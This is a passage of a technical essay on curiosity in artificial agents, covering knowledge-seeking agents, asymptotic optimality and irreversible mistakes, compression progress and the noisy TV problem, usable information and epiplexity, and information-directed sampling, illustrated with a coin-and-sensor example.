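The agent learns how its observations depend on its actions, which is not quite the same as learning what the environment is like. Suppose the sensor is normally right 90% of the time but might have been reversed, which would make it wrong 90% of the time. It would then report "heads" 90% of the time whether the coin is heads and the sensor is normal or the coin is tails and the sensor is reversed. No number of LOOKs can distinguish these hypotheses. The agent will predict future reports very well and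 no longer value using the sensor, but it still will not know which side is up.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of these agents in mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, running each set-up 50 times. An agent can move in four directions or stand still. It sees only its reward and which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile but gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures to estimate the value of each plan.

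Even a small maze has too many possible layouts to list. A 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile has $2^{36}$, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore gave the agents one of two simplified kinds of belief. In one version, the agent knows the layout and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is, which leaves at most 100 hypotheses. In the other, the agent has separate beliefs about each tile and has to discover the walls as well.

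With the narrow beliefs, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The dispenser's payouts are then the only noise in the maze, so the Square and Shannon agents stay with it. The KL agent wanders at random and explores slightly more than the others. With the broader beliefs, it explores much more than they do. In one run, it found the dispenser early but kept exploring, and by step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, since a single visit without a payout does not prove that a tile is empty.

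The difference is clearest in a maze with a tile that produces random observations from a large set. Aslanides reports that the Square and Shannon agents became fixated on the noise and did not explore, while the KL agent explored normally. He also compared how much reward the agents collected, although the knowledge-seekers do not care about reward. In a maze with a random dispenser, when the agents had narrow beliefs, the Square and Shannon agents both collected significantly more reward than the approximation of AIXI. Their preference for noise would have kept them at the dispenser, but Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why the AIXI approximation, which does seek reward, did worse.

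These results depend heavily on the starting beliefs the experimenters chose. All three knowledge-seekers explored more when they started out knowing less, because they had more to find out.

### A test that does not count bits

The fraction of a maze that an agent has visited is a reasonable measure of its exploration, but other environments have no obvious equivalent. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose a general comparison that resembles Blackwell's. One policy explores at least as well as another if a fixed random procedure can turn the history it collects into an imitation of the history the other would have collected. The imitation must become arbitrarily accurate given enough time, and the same procedure must work in every possible environment, so it can't depend on which one is real.

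The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play leaves the display on, showing digits and colours at random with known probabilities. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode. Inspection is the better way to explore, because an agent that has inspected could imitate the display by generating random digits and colours with the same probabilities. An agent that has chosen play cannot work out what inspection would have revealed while the alarm is silent, because however long the silence has lasted, the alarm might still ring.

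Viteri and colleagues prove that the Square and Shannon rewards favour play over inspection whatever the discount factor, so short-sighted planning alone does not explain the preference for noise.

Information gain does better here, though not perfectly. The example has a prior of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. An agent that inspects gets 1 bit immediately and on average 1 more from listening. An agent that plays also approaches 2 bits, because continued silence moves its credence that the alarm will never ring towards 1. An agent that maximises its total gain over an unlimited time would therefore have no preference between the modes without a discount, but with any discount it would inspect, because that gives it the same information sooner. Viteri and colleagues show that such ties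 cannot occur when there are finitely many environments, each with a positive prior. In that case, the undiscounted total gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration.

Other ways of rewarding changes in belief can go wrong even with finitely many environments. Viteri and colleagues consider rewarding an agent by the sum of the absolute changes in its credences. Suppose 16 environments are equally likely. An agent that learns the answer all at once gets $15/16 + 15 \times 1/16 = 1.875$. An agent that asks three yes-or-no questions, each of which rules out half the remaining environments, gets 1 for each answer and 3 in total. The agent would therefore prefer ending up with two environments still possible to knowing which one is real. The KL agent avoids this problem because bits of information gain add up the same way however the evidence arrives. It gets 4 bits for the complete answer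 and 3 for the three questions.

### Repairing AIXI's exploration

Most designers want an agent that eventually does something besides learn. They can still include the KL agent's goal in a reward-seeking agent, to correct AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early. Aslanides and colleagues saw this tendency in their approximations of AIXI, which effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, one approximation kept using a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

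A bad prior can make the problem much worse. If AIXI starts out almost certain that pressing the second button would end all rewards forever, it will never press the button and never find out that it was wrong. Leike shows that unlucky or malicious choices of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The definition of AIXI allows such priors because the prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language, and the definition permits any language that can express every program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method can alleviate these failures.

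Theorists judge such methods by comparing the agent's expected future reward with that of the best possible policy from the same point onward. If the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment on the list, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. If only the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, and it may still perform badly at times as long as those times become rare enough. AIXI does not meet even the weaker standard in general.

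Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does meet the weaker one. At each decision, it calculates how much information it expects from the best exploratory plan. If this exceeds a threshold, it behaves like the KL agent for a while. Otherwise it behaves like AIXI for one step and checks again. The threshold falls gradually to zero, so the agent can't ignore small gains forever. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the agent explores less and less often, and when it isn't exploring, its beliefs about the outcome of every course of action are roughly accurate.

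In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Inq that meets the stronger standard. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can do so in all computable environments. At each step, Inq chooses at random whether to explore, with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length, including ones already under way, and favours those from which it expects to learn more, but it never commits to finishing one. The probability of exploring falls to zero, so exploration eventually has almost no effect on its reward, but the agent never stops exploring. An agent that explored with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would also explore less and less often without ever stopping.

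The theorem requires a computable environment and an agent that does not become more far-sighted over time. In 10 by 10 mazes, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent, which picks one environment at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were real. In 20 by 20 mazes, Inq again matched BayesExp and did better than the Thompson sampling agent.

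### Mistakes that cannot be undone

As the paper introducing Inq points out, strong asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent that destroys itself on its first step, after which no action can earn any reward, therefore meets the standard.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point where it is no longer accessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become incapable of being destroyed. They call the second kind of agent incapacitated, because a real-world agent that could no longer find any way to come to harm would have lost most of its other abilities too.

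The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a state in which near-maximal rewards go on forever. Without such a state, there might always be something better still undiscovered. Since the agent cannot rule out any computable environment, it has to keep trying everything. If a recognisable opportunity for disaster keeps coming up, and taking it has at least some fixed probability of causing disaster, the agent will keep taking it until disaster happens. With a risk of one in a thousand each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

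Much of the theory of learning from rewards avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misdirected the field, because algorithms that rely on it ignore the mistakes that matter most. One reply is that an agent doesn't need to be asymptotically optimal. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, for example, because AIXI explores too little. AIXI refuses to press a button that it believes would be catastrophic, which seems sensible if the belief is right. But it can't find out whether the belief is right without pressing the button or getting evidence from somewhere else.

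The KL agent's aversion to traps can delay a risk without preventing it. Suppose a passage leads to a room with 10 bits of information, but entering the passage carries a 1% chance of a collapse that ends all further observation. Another 5 bits are available outside. Going in at once gives the agent $0.99 \times 15 = 14.85$ bits on average, while learning everything outside first gives it $5 + 0.99 \times 10 = 14.9$ bits. The agent therefore learns everything outside and then takes the risk.

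Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to gain more information. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In a simple environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than its rather weak mentor and than existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its guarantee is more modest than Inq's, because Mentee may never discover an opportunity that the mentor would not have tried. That limitation seems acceptable for an agent that can do irreversible damage.

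### What no computer can run

Nobody can build AIXI or Inq exactly as defined, because neither is computable. Leike shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program could settle on AIXI's choices even if it could revise each answer finitely many times. For any given margin above zero, there is a limit computable policy whose expected reward is within that margin of AIXI's. Leike also constructs a limit computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

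The KL agent uses the same mixture of all computable environments, so it has similar problems. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyses them for both the Shannon and the KL agent. More generally, no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Inq would be computable with a finite list of environments, but somebody would have to choose the list, and the guarantee would hold only if the list included the real environment.

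## Learning progress and learners with limited computation

The KL agent averages over every computable environment, which no computer can do. A learner that can run on a computer usually has one model of its observations and gradually improves it. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding such a learner for improving that model.

### Rewarding better compression

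Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe the record. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes very little space to write down, but it saves a great deal of space in recording how apples fall. Whenever the agent finds a better model, it gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. If $L(m; h)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the history $h$ using the model $m$, the reward at step $t$ is:

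$$r_t = L(m_{t-1}; h_t) - L(m_t; h_t)$$

Both terms describe the same history, so only a change in the model can produce a reward. $L$ must include the bits needed to describe the model. Otherwise the agent could copy its whole history into the model and claim a large saving.

Suppose the screen counts from 1 to 16 over and over. A learner that has not noticed the pattern needs 4 bits for each number, or 400 bits for the first 100. If the rule takes 30 bits to state, discovering it earns a reward of 370 bits. After that, the learner predicts every number perfectly, so it can save no more bits and earns no more reward.

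If the numbers are random, encoding 100 of them takes 400 bits even with the best possible model. A learner that at first expected numbers from 1 to 32 would use 5 bits for each, so it could still save 100 bits by learning the true range. After that, it could not improve its model any further. Schmidhuber compares an agent that always stays in the dark with one in front of a screen of white noise. Both soon have nothing more to learn, although by Shannon's measure the noise carries a lot of information.

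One weakness is that the reward depends on when the learner discovers a pattern. If it noticed the counting pattern after 1,000 numbers instead of 100, it would save 3,970 bits instead of 370. An agent that could control its own compression could therefore get more reward by collecting a lot of patterned data before looking for the pattern. Information gain does not have this problem, because its total is the same however the evidence arrives. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) uses a version of the reward that limits the incentive to hoard data. It measures how much a single update of the model improves predictions over a fixed number of later observations, and subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering.

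An agent like AIXI would not need a separate reward for curiosity, since it explores whenever it expects exploring to increase its total reward. Schmidhuber argues that an agent with limited computation should have curiosity built in, because discovering its usefulness from scratch could take far too long. He acknowledges that this argument ignores the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

### Prediction error and noise

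A simpler way to make an agent curious is to reward it for observations that its model predicted badly. Schmidhuber used this reward in 1990, before he turned to learning progress. The reward is the Shannon agent's utility calculated with a learned model, and it draws agents to noise, the same problem Aslanides saw in his mazes. Researchers call this attraction to noise the noisy TV problem.

Prediction error is easy to calculate and often works well when the environment has little randomness. Learning progress is harder to calculate because the agent has to keep retraining its model to find out how much each observation helped. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this retraining by using a sequence model, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained it to predict observations in many randomly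 generated environments, then fixed its weights. In a new environment, its predictions still improve as its input includes more observations, which is called in-context learning.

They trained agents on three rewards calculated from this model's predictions:

- Prediction error is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the observation.
- The repeat reward is how much better the model would have predicted the observation if it had already seen the same action produce the same result.
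- The future reward is how much better the model predicts all later observations in the episode when its input includes this observation than when its input leaves it out.

The table uses the coin to compare these with information gain. It gives the average reward in bits for a first action when the agent will LOOK twice afterwards.

| Reward | LOOK | WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 4 |
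| Repeat reward | 0.714 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.531 | 0 |
| Future reward | 0.411 | 0 |

The future reward is lower than the information gain because later looks provide some of the same information. With more looks to come, the future reward would rise towards 0.531. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, on average, information gain lies between the future reward and the repeat reward if an action's result does not depend on what happened before it.

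They tested the rewards in three environments of this kind. In the first, the agent measured an unknown function at points in a square divided into a checkerboard, with noisy measurements in some tiles and much cleaner ones in others. The second was Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret code of coloured pegs. In the noisy version, the game replaced every peg of one particular colour in a guess with a randomly coloured peg before giving feedback. The third was Alchemy, in which the agent applies one of 6 potions to one of 108 possible stones and has to learn the rules that determine the resulting stone. In the noisy version, one type of stone turned into a random stone.

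In Mastermind and Alchemy without noise, prediction error did about as well as the other rewards. With noise, it did worse than choosing actions at random in all three environments. In the checkerboard, the agent's knowledge of the function got steadily worse during training, even as its reward rose. The repeat and future rewards did well in every case, and in the checkerboard they did as well as training the agent directly on the test score. Among 1,000 randomly chosen sets of measurements, the 10% with the highest prediction error clustered in the noisy tiles, while the 10% with the highest future reward avoided them.

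The advantage over prediction error is convincing but may not carry over to environments where one observation affects the next. Suppose each random number stays on the screen for two steps. The first showing makes the second predictable, so the future reward gives the agent 4 bits for every new number. The agent would again WATCH noise forever. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this kind of bias remains however long the episode lasts. They also prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in all such environments.

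### A screen with a secret seed

All these rewards treat noise as unpredictable to any observer, but whether an observer can predict a sequence may depend on how much computation it can do.

Suppose the screen's numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The agent knows the program but not the seed, which has 20 bits and therefore $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible values. An ideal Bayesian works out what the screen would show under each seed and discards the seeds that don't match. Each number eliminates about 15 in 16 of the remaining wrong seeds. On average, about one wrong seed is left after five numbers and about 1/16 after six. From then on, the ideal Bayesian can almost certainly predict every number.

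With enough computation, the KL agent would therefore prefer to WATCH this screen at first. The first number provides about 4 bits of information about the seed, while a LOOK provides 0.531 bits about the coin. After five or six numbers, the agent would switch from the screen to the coin.

A learner that cannot search the seeds learns nothing from the same observations. Each new number surprises it by 4 bits, however many it has already seen, so its reward for compression progress is zero, as it would be for true noise. A laptop could quickly search a million seeds, but no realistic computer could try every 256-bit seed, even though an ideal Bayesian could identify such a seed from about 64 numbers.

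Shannon's theory describes only the ideal observer. The sequence has an entropy of 20 bits however long it is, because the seed determines everything else. A deterministic calculation $f$ can't increase entropy, so $H(f(X)) \leq H(X)$. It also can't increase information about any other variable, so $I(f(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$, a result known as the data processing inequality. Yet people learn things by calculating. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. By Shannon's measure it gained almost no information, which is another form of the problem of logical omniscience.

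### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with one that can use only certain methods of prediction. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of those methods, which they call a predictive family. Each method $f$ takes an observation $x$, or nothing (written $\varnothing$), and returns probabilities for $Y$. The observer's uncertainty is the average surprise of the best method in the set:

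$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity for an observer that sees nothing. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is the difference between the two:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this equals mutual information. Usable information is never negative, because the definition requires that the observer can always ignore $X$. Unlike mutual information, it can be asymmetric. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so the primes contain more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

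On the seeded screen, the first six numbers have almost 4 bits of mutual information with the seventh, but about zero usable information for an observer that can run the generator but not search the seeds. If a faster computer finds the seed and displays it, the observer can predict the seventh number, so the usable information rises to 4 bits without any new observation. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decrypting a message, and say that usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes such cases as making existing information more usable without creating any. The disagreement seems mostly verbal, since the inequality is about mutual information, which still satisfies it.

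Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information when the data are complex. Xu and colleagues prove that for suitably simple predictive families, the estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples. In one experiment, they tried to recover the order of the 20 frames in videos of moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to order them. The usable information for a particular neural network was higher between nearby frames, which was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

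Usable information is an average, like Lindley's measure. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which is negative when the model would have done better by ignoring its input.

### Epiplexity

A learner on the seeded screen has 4 bits of uncertainty about each number and has learned almost nothing. Another learner could have the same uncertainty after learning a great deal, if its data contained both a complicated pattern and some noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore measure the pattern and the noise separately. Let $X$ be the whole dataset, and consider every program $P$ that can calculate probabilities for $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best program $P^*$ is the one with the smallest total of its own length and its average surprise:

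$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues prove what this implies for secure pseudorandom generators, which most cryptographers believe exist, although nobody has proved it. If a generator turns a seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits of output, then for observers that run in polynomial time:

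$$H_{\text{Poly}} > n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{Poly}} \leq c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(k)$ is a tiny number that limits how well any such observer can tell the output from true randomness. To the observer, almost all of the output looks random, and there is almost no structure to learn. A thousand numbers from the screen have a Shannon entropy of 20 bits, but a learner that can't search for the seed sees about 4,000 bits of noise. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so the 20-bit seed is only an illustration.

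In practice, researchers can estimate epiplexity while they train a neural network. They add up how many more bits the network needed for each piece of data when it first saw it than it needs at the end of training:

$$S \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(z_i)}\right)$$

This is very close to Schmidhuber's reward summed over training. Finzi and colleagues describe it as a rough method and also give a more rigorous one, which is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The rough estimate is often several times larger, but both methods rank datasets by amount of structure in mostly the same order.

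One experiment used elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. Neural networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the networks learned quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high but epiplexity was not. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that generates the data is a poor predictor of how much a learner with limited computation can learn from the data.

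Another experiment was more like the seeded screen. A network had to predict the result of applying rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, without seeing the first $h$ cells. The lowest total surprise it could reach was $h$ bits, and it reached this for small $h$. The computation required grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the network had learned to try all $2^h$ possibilities and eliminate those that did not fit. The epiplexity also rose with $h$ over this range. The network had therefore learned a search procedure that was not in the program generating the data.

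Epiplexity may also help decide which data are worth learning from. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either with the moves before the final position or with the final position first. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on that order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were better at judging who was ahead. In an earlier experiment by another group, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model learned from 125 billion tokens of text, chosen to favour sources on which its predictions were improving fastest. Finzi and colleagues found that text selected this way also had higher epiplexity, and the model did better on later tests than one trained without the selection. These results only show a correlation, and epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

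Epiplexity can also be a misleading measure of how much an agent knows, because it can fall when the agent discovers the real explanation for its data. With more computation, a learner may replace a long list of approximate rules with a simple program. This happened with rule 54. Once networks had enough computation to apply the rule step by step, their epiplexity dropped sharply, although they understood the data better.

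### Should knowledge depend on the learner?

If these quantities measure knowledge, or at least what there is to know, then the amount depends on the observer's methods and sometimes on its training. One could object that facts about the seed should not depend on who is looking at the screen.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows why this matters in practice. Some systems that make decisions about people first convert their records into a form meant to hide attributes such as race or gender. Designers test this by training another network to recover the attribute, and they adjust the system until that network fails. On three standard datasets, the resulting records usually hid the attribute well from the type of network used in training but leaked more of it to other types, so passing the test did not show that the information was gone.

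Xu and colleagues call such explicit assumptions "a feature instead of a bug", and Finzi and colleagues also regard dependence on the observer as essential. They seem to be right when the question is what a learner can find out. Two people who see the same encrypted message know different things about its contents if only one of them has the key. The ideal Bayesian is no more neutral, since it also needs a list of hypotheses and assumes unlimited computation. But this does not make truth depend on the learner, because the seed has a definite value and a learner convinced of a different one is mistaken, whatever its methods.

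A learner may also be unable to find a good method even when one is available. Suppose the seed is fixed at 714,025. Some quick program has that number built in and predicts the screen perfectly. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes this program, the numbers count as predictable under usable information, even if no learner could ever discover which program it was. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information for limiting only the time it takes to use a model, not the time it takes to find one. Their estimates from neural networks do count training time, but their formal definition also chooses the best program from all those that run quickly enough, so it has the same problem when the seed is fixed. Their theorem about generators avoids the problem by averaging over random seeds, since no single seed built into a program would then help much. For an agent that has to learn, the measure should include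 the time spent searching for the program.

### Varied sampling and curiosity

Language-model agents have revived the argument about what curiosity is. When such an agent needs new ideas, its designers often make the model's choice of words more random, generate many answers and keep the best, or have it explore a tree of possible next steps. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, whose authors include Schmidhuber, argue that such an agent is only sampling in different ways from a model that stays the same. They would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions:

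1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve because of what it observes during the current task.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the model's input.

An agent that also decides for itself what to investigate would count as curious in an open-ended way.

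Amayuelas and colleagues base their argument mainly on the designs of published systems and report no experiment of their own. Some methods described as curious reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability. That reward reflects the model's own output and provides little information about the environment. Other methods store lessons from past failures or build a library of skills, but do not choose actions in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite a study by Leon Engländer and colleagues as finding that agents discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it. If so, the agents have a real weakness in using information, but this is not evidence that they were not trying to find it.

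One reply is that a language model does learn during a task, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its input. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions, but not the third or fourth on its own. This concession weakens the argument from fixed weights, because an ideal Bayesian such as the KL agent also uses a fixed rule to turn observations into predictions, and nobody would conclude that it is not curious. The third condition matters most. The agents that Elmoznino and colleagues trained come close to meeting it, since they chose actions to improve the predictions of a model whose weights never changed. The fourth is more like a requirement for a good memory, which is useful in a curious agent but seems separate from curiosity.

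The paper describes some language-model systems that choose actions to learn. WorldLLM, for example, keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them as results come in, and looks for observations that the hypotheses predict badly. In its tests, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, which Amayuelas and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating progress. A reward with better theoretical properties can still do worse when the agent has to estimate it.

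Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for the third condition. The experimenter gives the agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the most informative one. The experimenter then removes whatever signal is supposed to make the agent curious and checks that the preference disappears. Acting more randomly would not be enough to pass. An agent that chose at random between LOOK and WATCH would do each about half the time, although only one of them could teach it anything about the coin.

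## Rules that weigh information against reward

The coin agent can LOOK indefinitely, but it earns nothing until it BETs. Finding the best balance between looking and betting by comparing every possible plan, as AIXI does, is rarely feasible. Information-directed sampling, from the theory of repeated decisions, and expected free energy, from neuroscience, are simpler rules. Both score each action by combining estimates of how much it will teach the agent and how much reward it will bring.

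### Regret per bit

Regret is the reward that an agent loses by not knowing the best action from the start. Let $A^*$ be the action with the highest expected reward given the truth about the environment, and let $R_t(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would earn in round $t$. If the agent takes the actions $A_1, \ldots, A_T$, its expected regret is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_t(A^*) - R_t(A_t)\big)$$

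An agent that keeps making the same mistake has linear regret, which grows in proportion to $T$. If an agent learns well enough, its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule based on two numbers for each action. $\Delta(a)$ is the action's expected regret in the current round, and $g(a)$ is the mutual information between $A^*$ and the observation that the action would produce. The agent chooses its action at random, with the probabilities $\pi$ that minimise the information ratio:

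$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

Here $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are averages over the actions, weighted by $\pi$. The ratio is the squared regret that the agent accepts for each bit about which action is best. If it never exceeds some number $\lambda$, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \leq \sqrt{\lambda\, H(A^*)\, T}$$

The proof rests on the fact that there is only so much to learn:

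1. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in a round is $\sqrt{\Psi g}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\lambda g}$.
2. The expected information gains of all rounds add up to at most $H(A^*)$, because the agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with.
3. With that total fixed, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round provides the same amount, $H(A^*)/T$. Total regret is therefore at most $T\sqrt{\lambda H(A^*)/T}$, which equals the bound.

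The bound holds for any policy but is useful only if $\lambda$ is small. Russo and Van Roy show that if the agent sees the reward from each action, and rewards vary by at most 1, the rule keeps the ratio at or below half the number of actions. This limit applies when information is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The ratio can be far lower when one action is informative about many others.

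### The coin over many rounds

Suppose the coin agent plays many rounds with the same coin. In each round it either LOOKs, which earns no reward, or BETs, and it still does not see the results of its bets until the end. This differs from Russo and Van Roy's set-up, but the regret bound still holds because the three steps above do not depend on seeing rewards.

The best action is to bet on the side that is up, which pays 1 every time, so a LOOK has a regret of 1. If the agent's credence in the likelier side is $p$, a bet on that side has an expected regret of $1-p$ and provides no information. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of looking and $g$ the information from a LOOK. The ratio is then:

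$$\Psi(\alpha) = \frac{\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-p)\big)^2}{\alpha g} = \frac{(1-p+\alpha p)^2}{\alpha g}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2\alpha p = 1 - p + \alpha p$, so $\alpha = (1-p)/p$. At the start $p$ is 0.5, so $\alpha = 1$ and the agent is certain to look. After one report $p$ is 0.9, so it looks with probability $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ and otherwise bets on the side reported. Each further report for the same side divides the probability of looking by nine.

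| Lead of one side in reports | Credence in that side | Probability of looking | Expected regret per round | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.2 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 1/81 | 0.024 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 1/729 | 0.003 | 1.58 |

The ratio never exceeds 1.88 and the coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bound on expected regret over 100 rounds is $\sqrt{1.88 \times 1 \times 100}$, or about 13.7. The agent's actual expected regret is about 5.

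Some popular rules do much worse here. Thompson sampling, in the version for single actions, takes each action with the probability that it is best. A LOOK is never the best action in a round, so this agent always bets on a random side and loses 50 in 100 rounds. The knowledge gradient is based on the value of only one observation at a time, so an agent using it looks once, then always bets on a side that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and loses 10.9. An agent using information-directed sampling keeps looking occasionally because the second look, though it has no value alone, provides some information.

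The rule needs randomness for a similar reason. If an agent's credence alone determined its action, it would have to bet at some credence to earn anything. Betting would leave that credence unchanged, so the agent would bet in every later round, and any remaining chance of error would reduce its expected earnings by the same amount each time. Russo and Van Roy make this argument with a choice between a familiar action and an uncertain one.

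An agent that knows the number of rounds can do better. If it looks until one side leads by two reports and bets from then on, it loses only about 3.6 in 100 rounds. Information-directed sampling ignores how many rounds remain, which can increase its losses when there are few. Since $g$ cancels out of the formula for $\alpha$, an agent using this rule would start by looking even if the sensor were right only 51% of the time. It would then spend most of the first 100 rounds looking and lose more than an agent that just guessed.

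### Choosing what is worth learning

Information-directed sampling gives weight only to information about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that can display any number of products to a customer. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, the next best 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. The shop does not know her order of preference, but it does not need to, because displaying everything is always best. An agent that also valued information about her tastes might hide her favourite to find out what she would choose instead, then hide that product to find out her next choice. For the same reason, an agent using information-directed sampling, unlike the KL agent, would not WATCH a screen to learn its range.

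Even the best action may take too much information to learn, so Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, let the designer choose a learning target, which is whatever the agent should try to find out. A robot that might work anywhere in the physical world, for example, would need an infinite or impractically large number of bits to identify its environment. An agent that stored everything relevant it observed would eventually run out of memory, a problem Lu and colleagues call the curse of knowledge. The designer therefore also has to decide what the agent should retain. A program that learns arcade games from screen images might keep estimates of how good each move is and discard most of what the images reveal.

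Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden number from 1 to 1,024 in every round, and loses 1/1,024 of a point for each unit its guess is off. Identifying the number takes 10 bits. If the agent's target is only the block of 32 numbers that contains it, the agent needs 5 bits, and a guess near the middle of the block loses at most 1.6% of a point. The agent then has no reason to look further, so it may keep losing up to that much in every round. Whether this is acceptable depends on how scarce memory and time are, which the designer must judge.

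### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. It treats brains, and living systems generally, as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. If the agent's model gives the probability $p(o, x)$ to the observation $o$ together with the hidden state $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the agent's credence in $x$, this quantity is:

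$$F = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{p(o,x)} = -\log_2 p(o) + D\big(Q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid o)\big)$$

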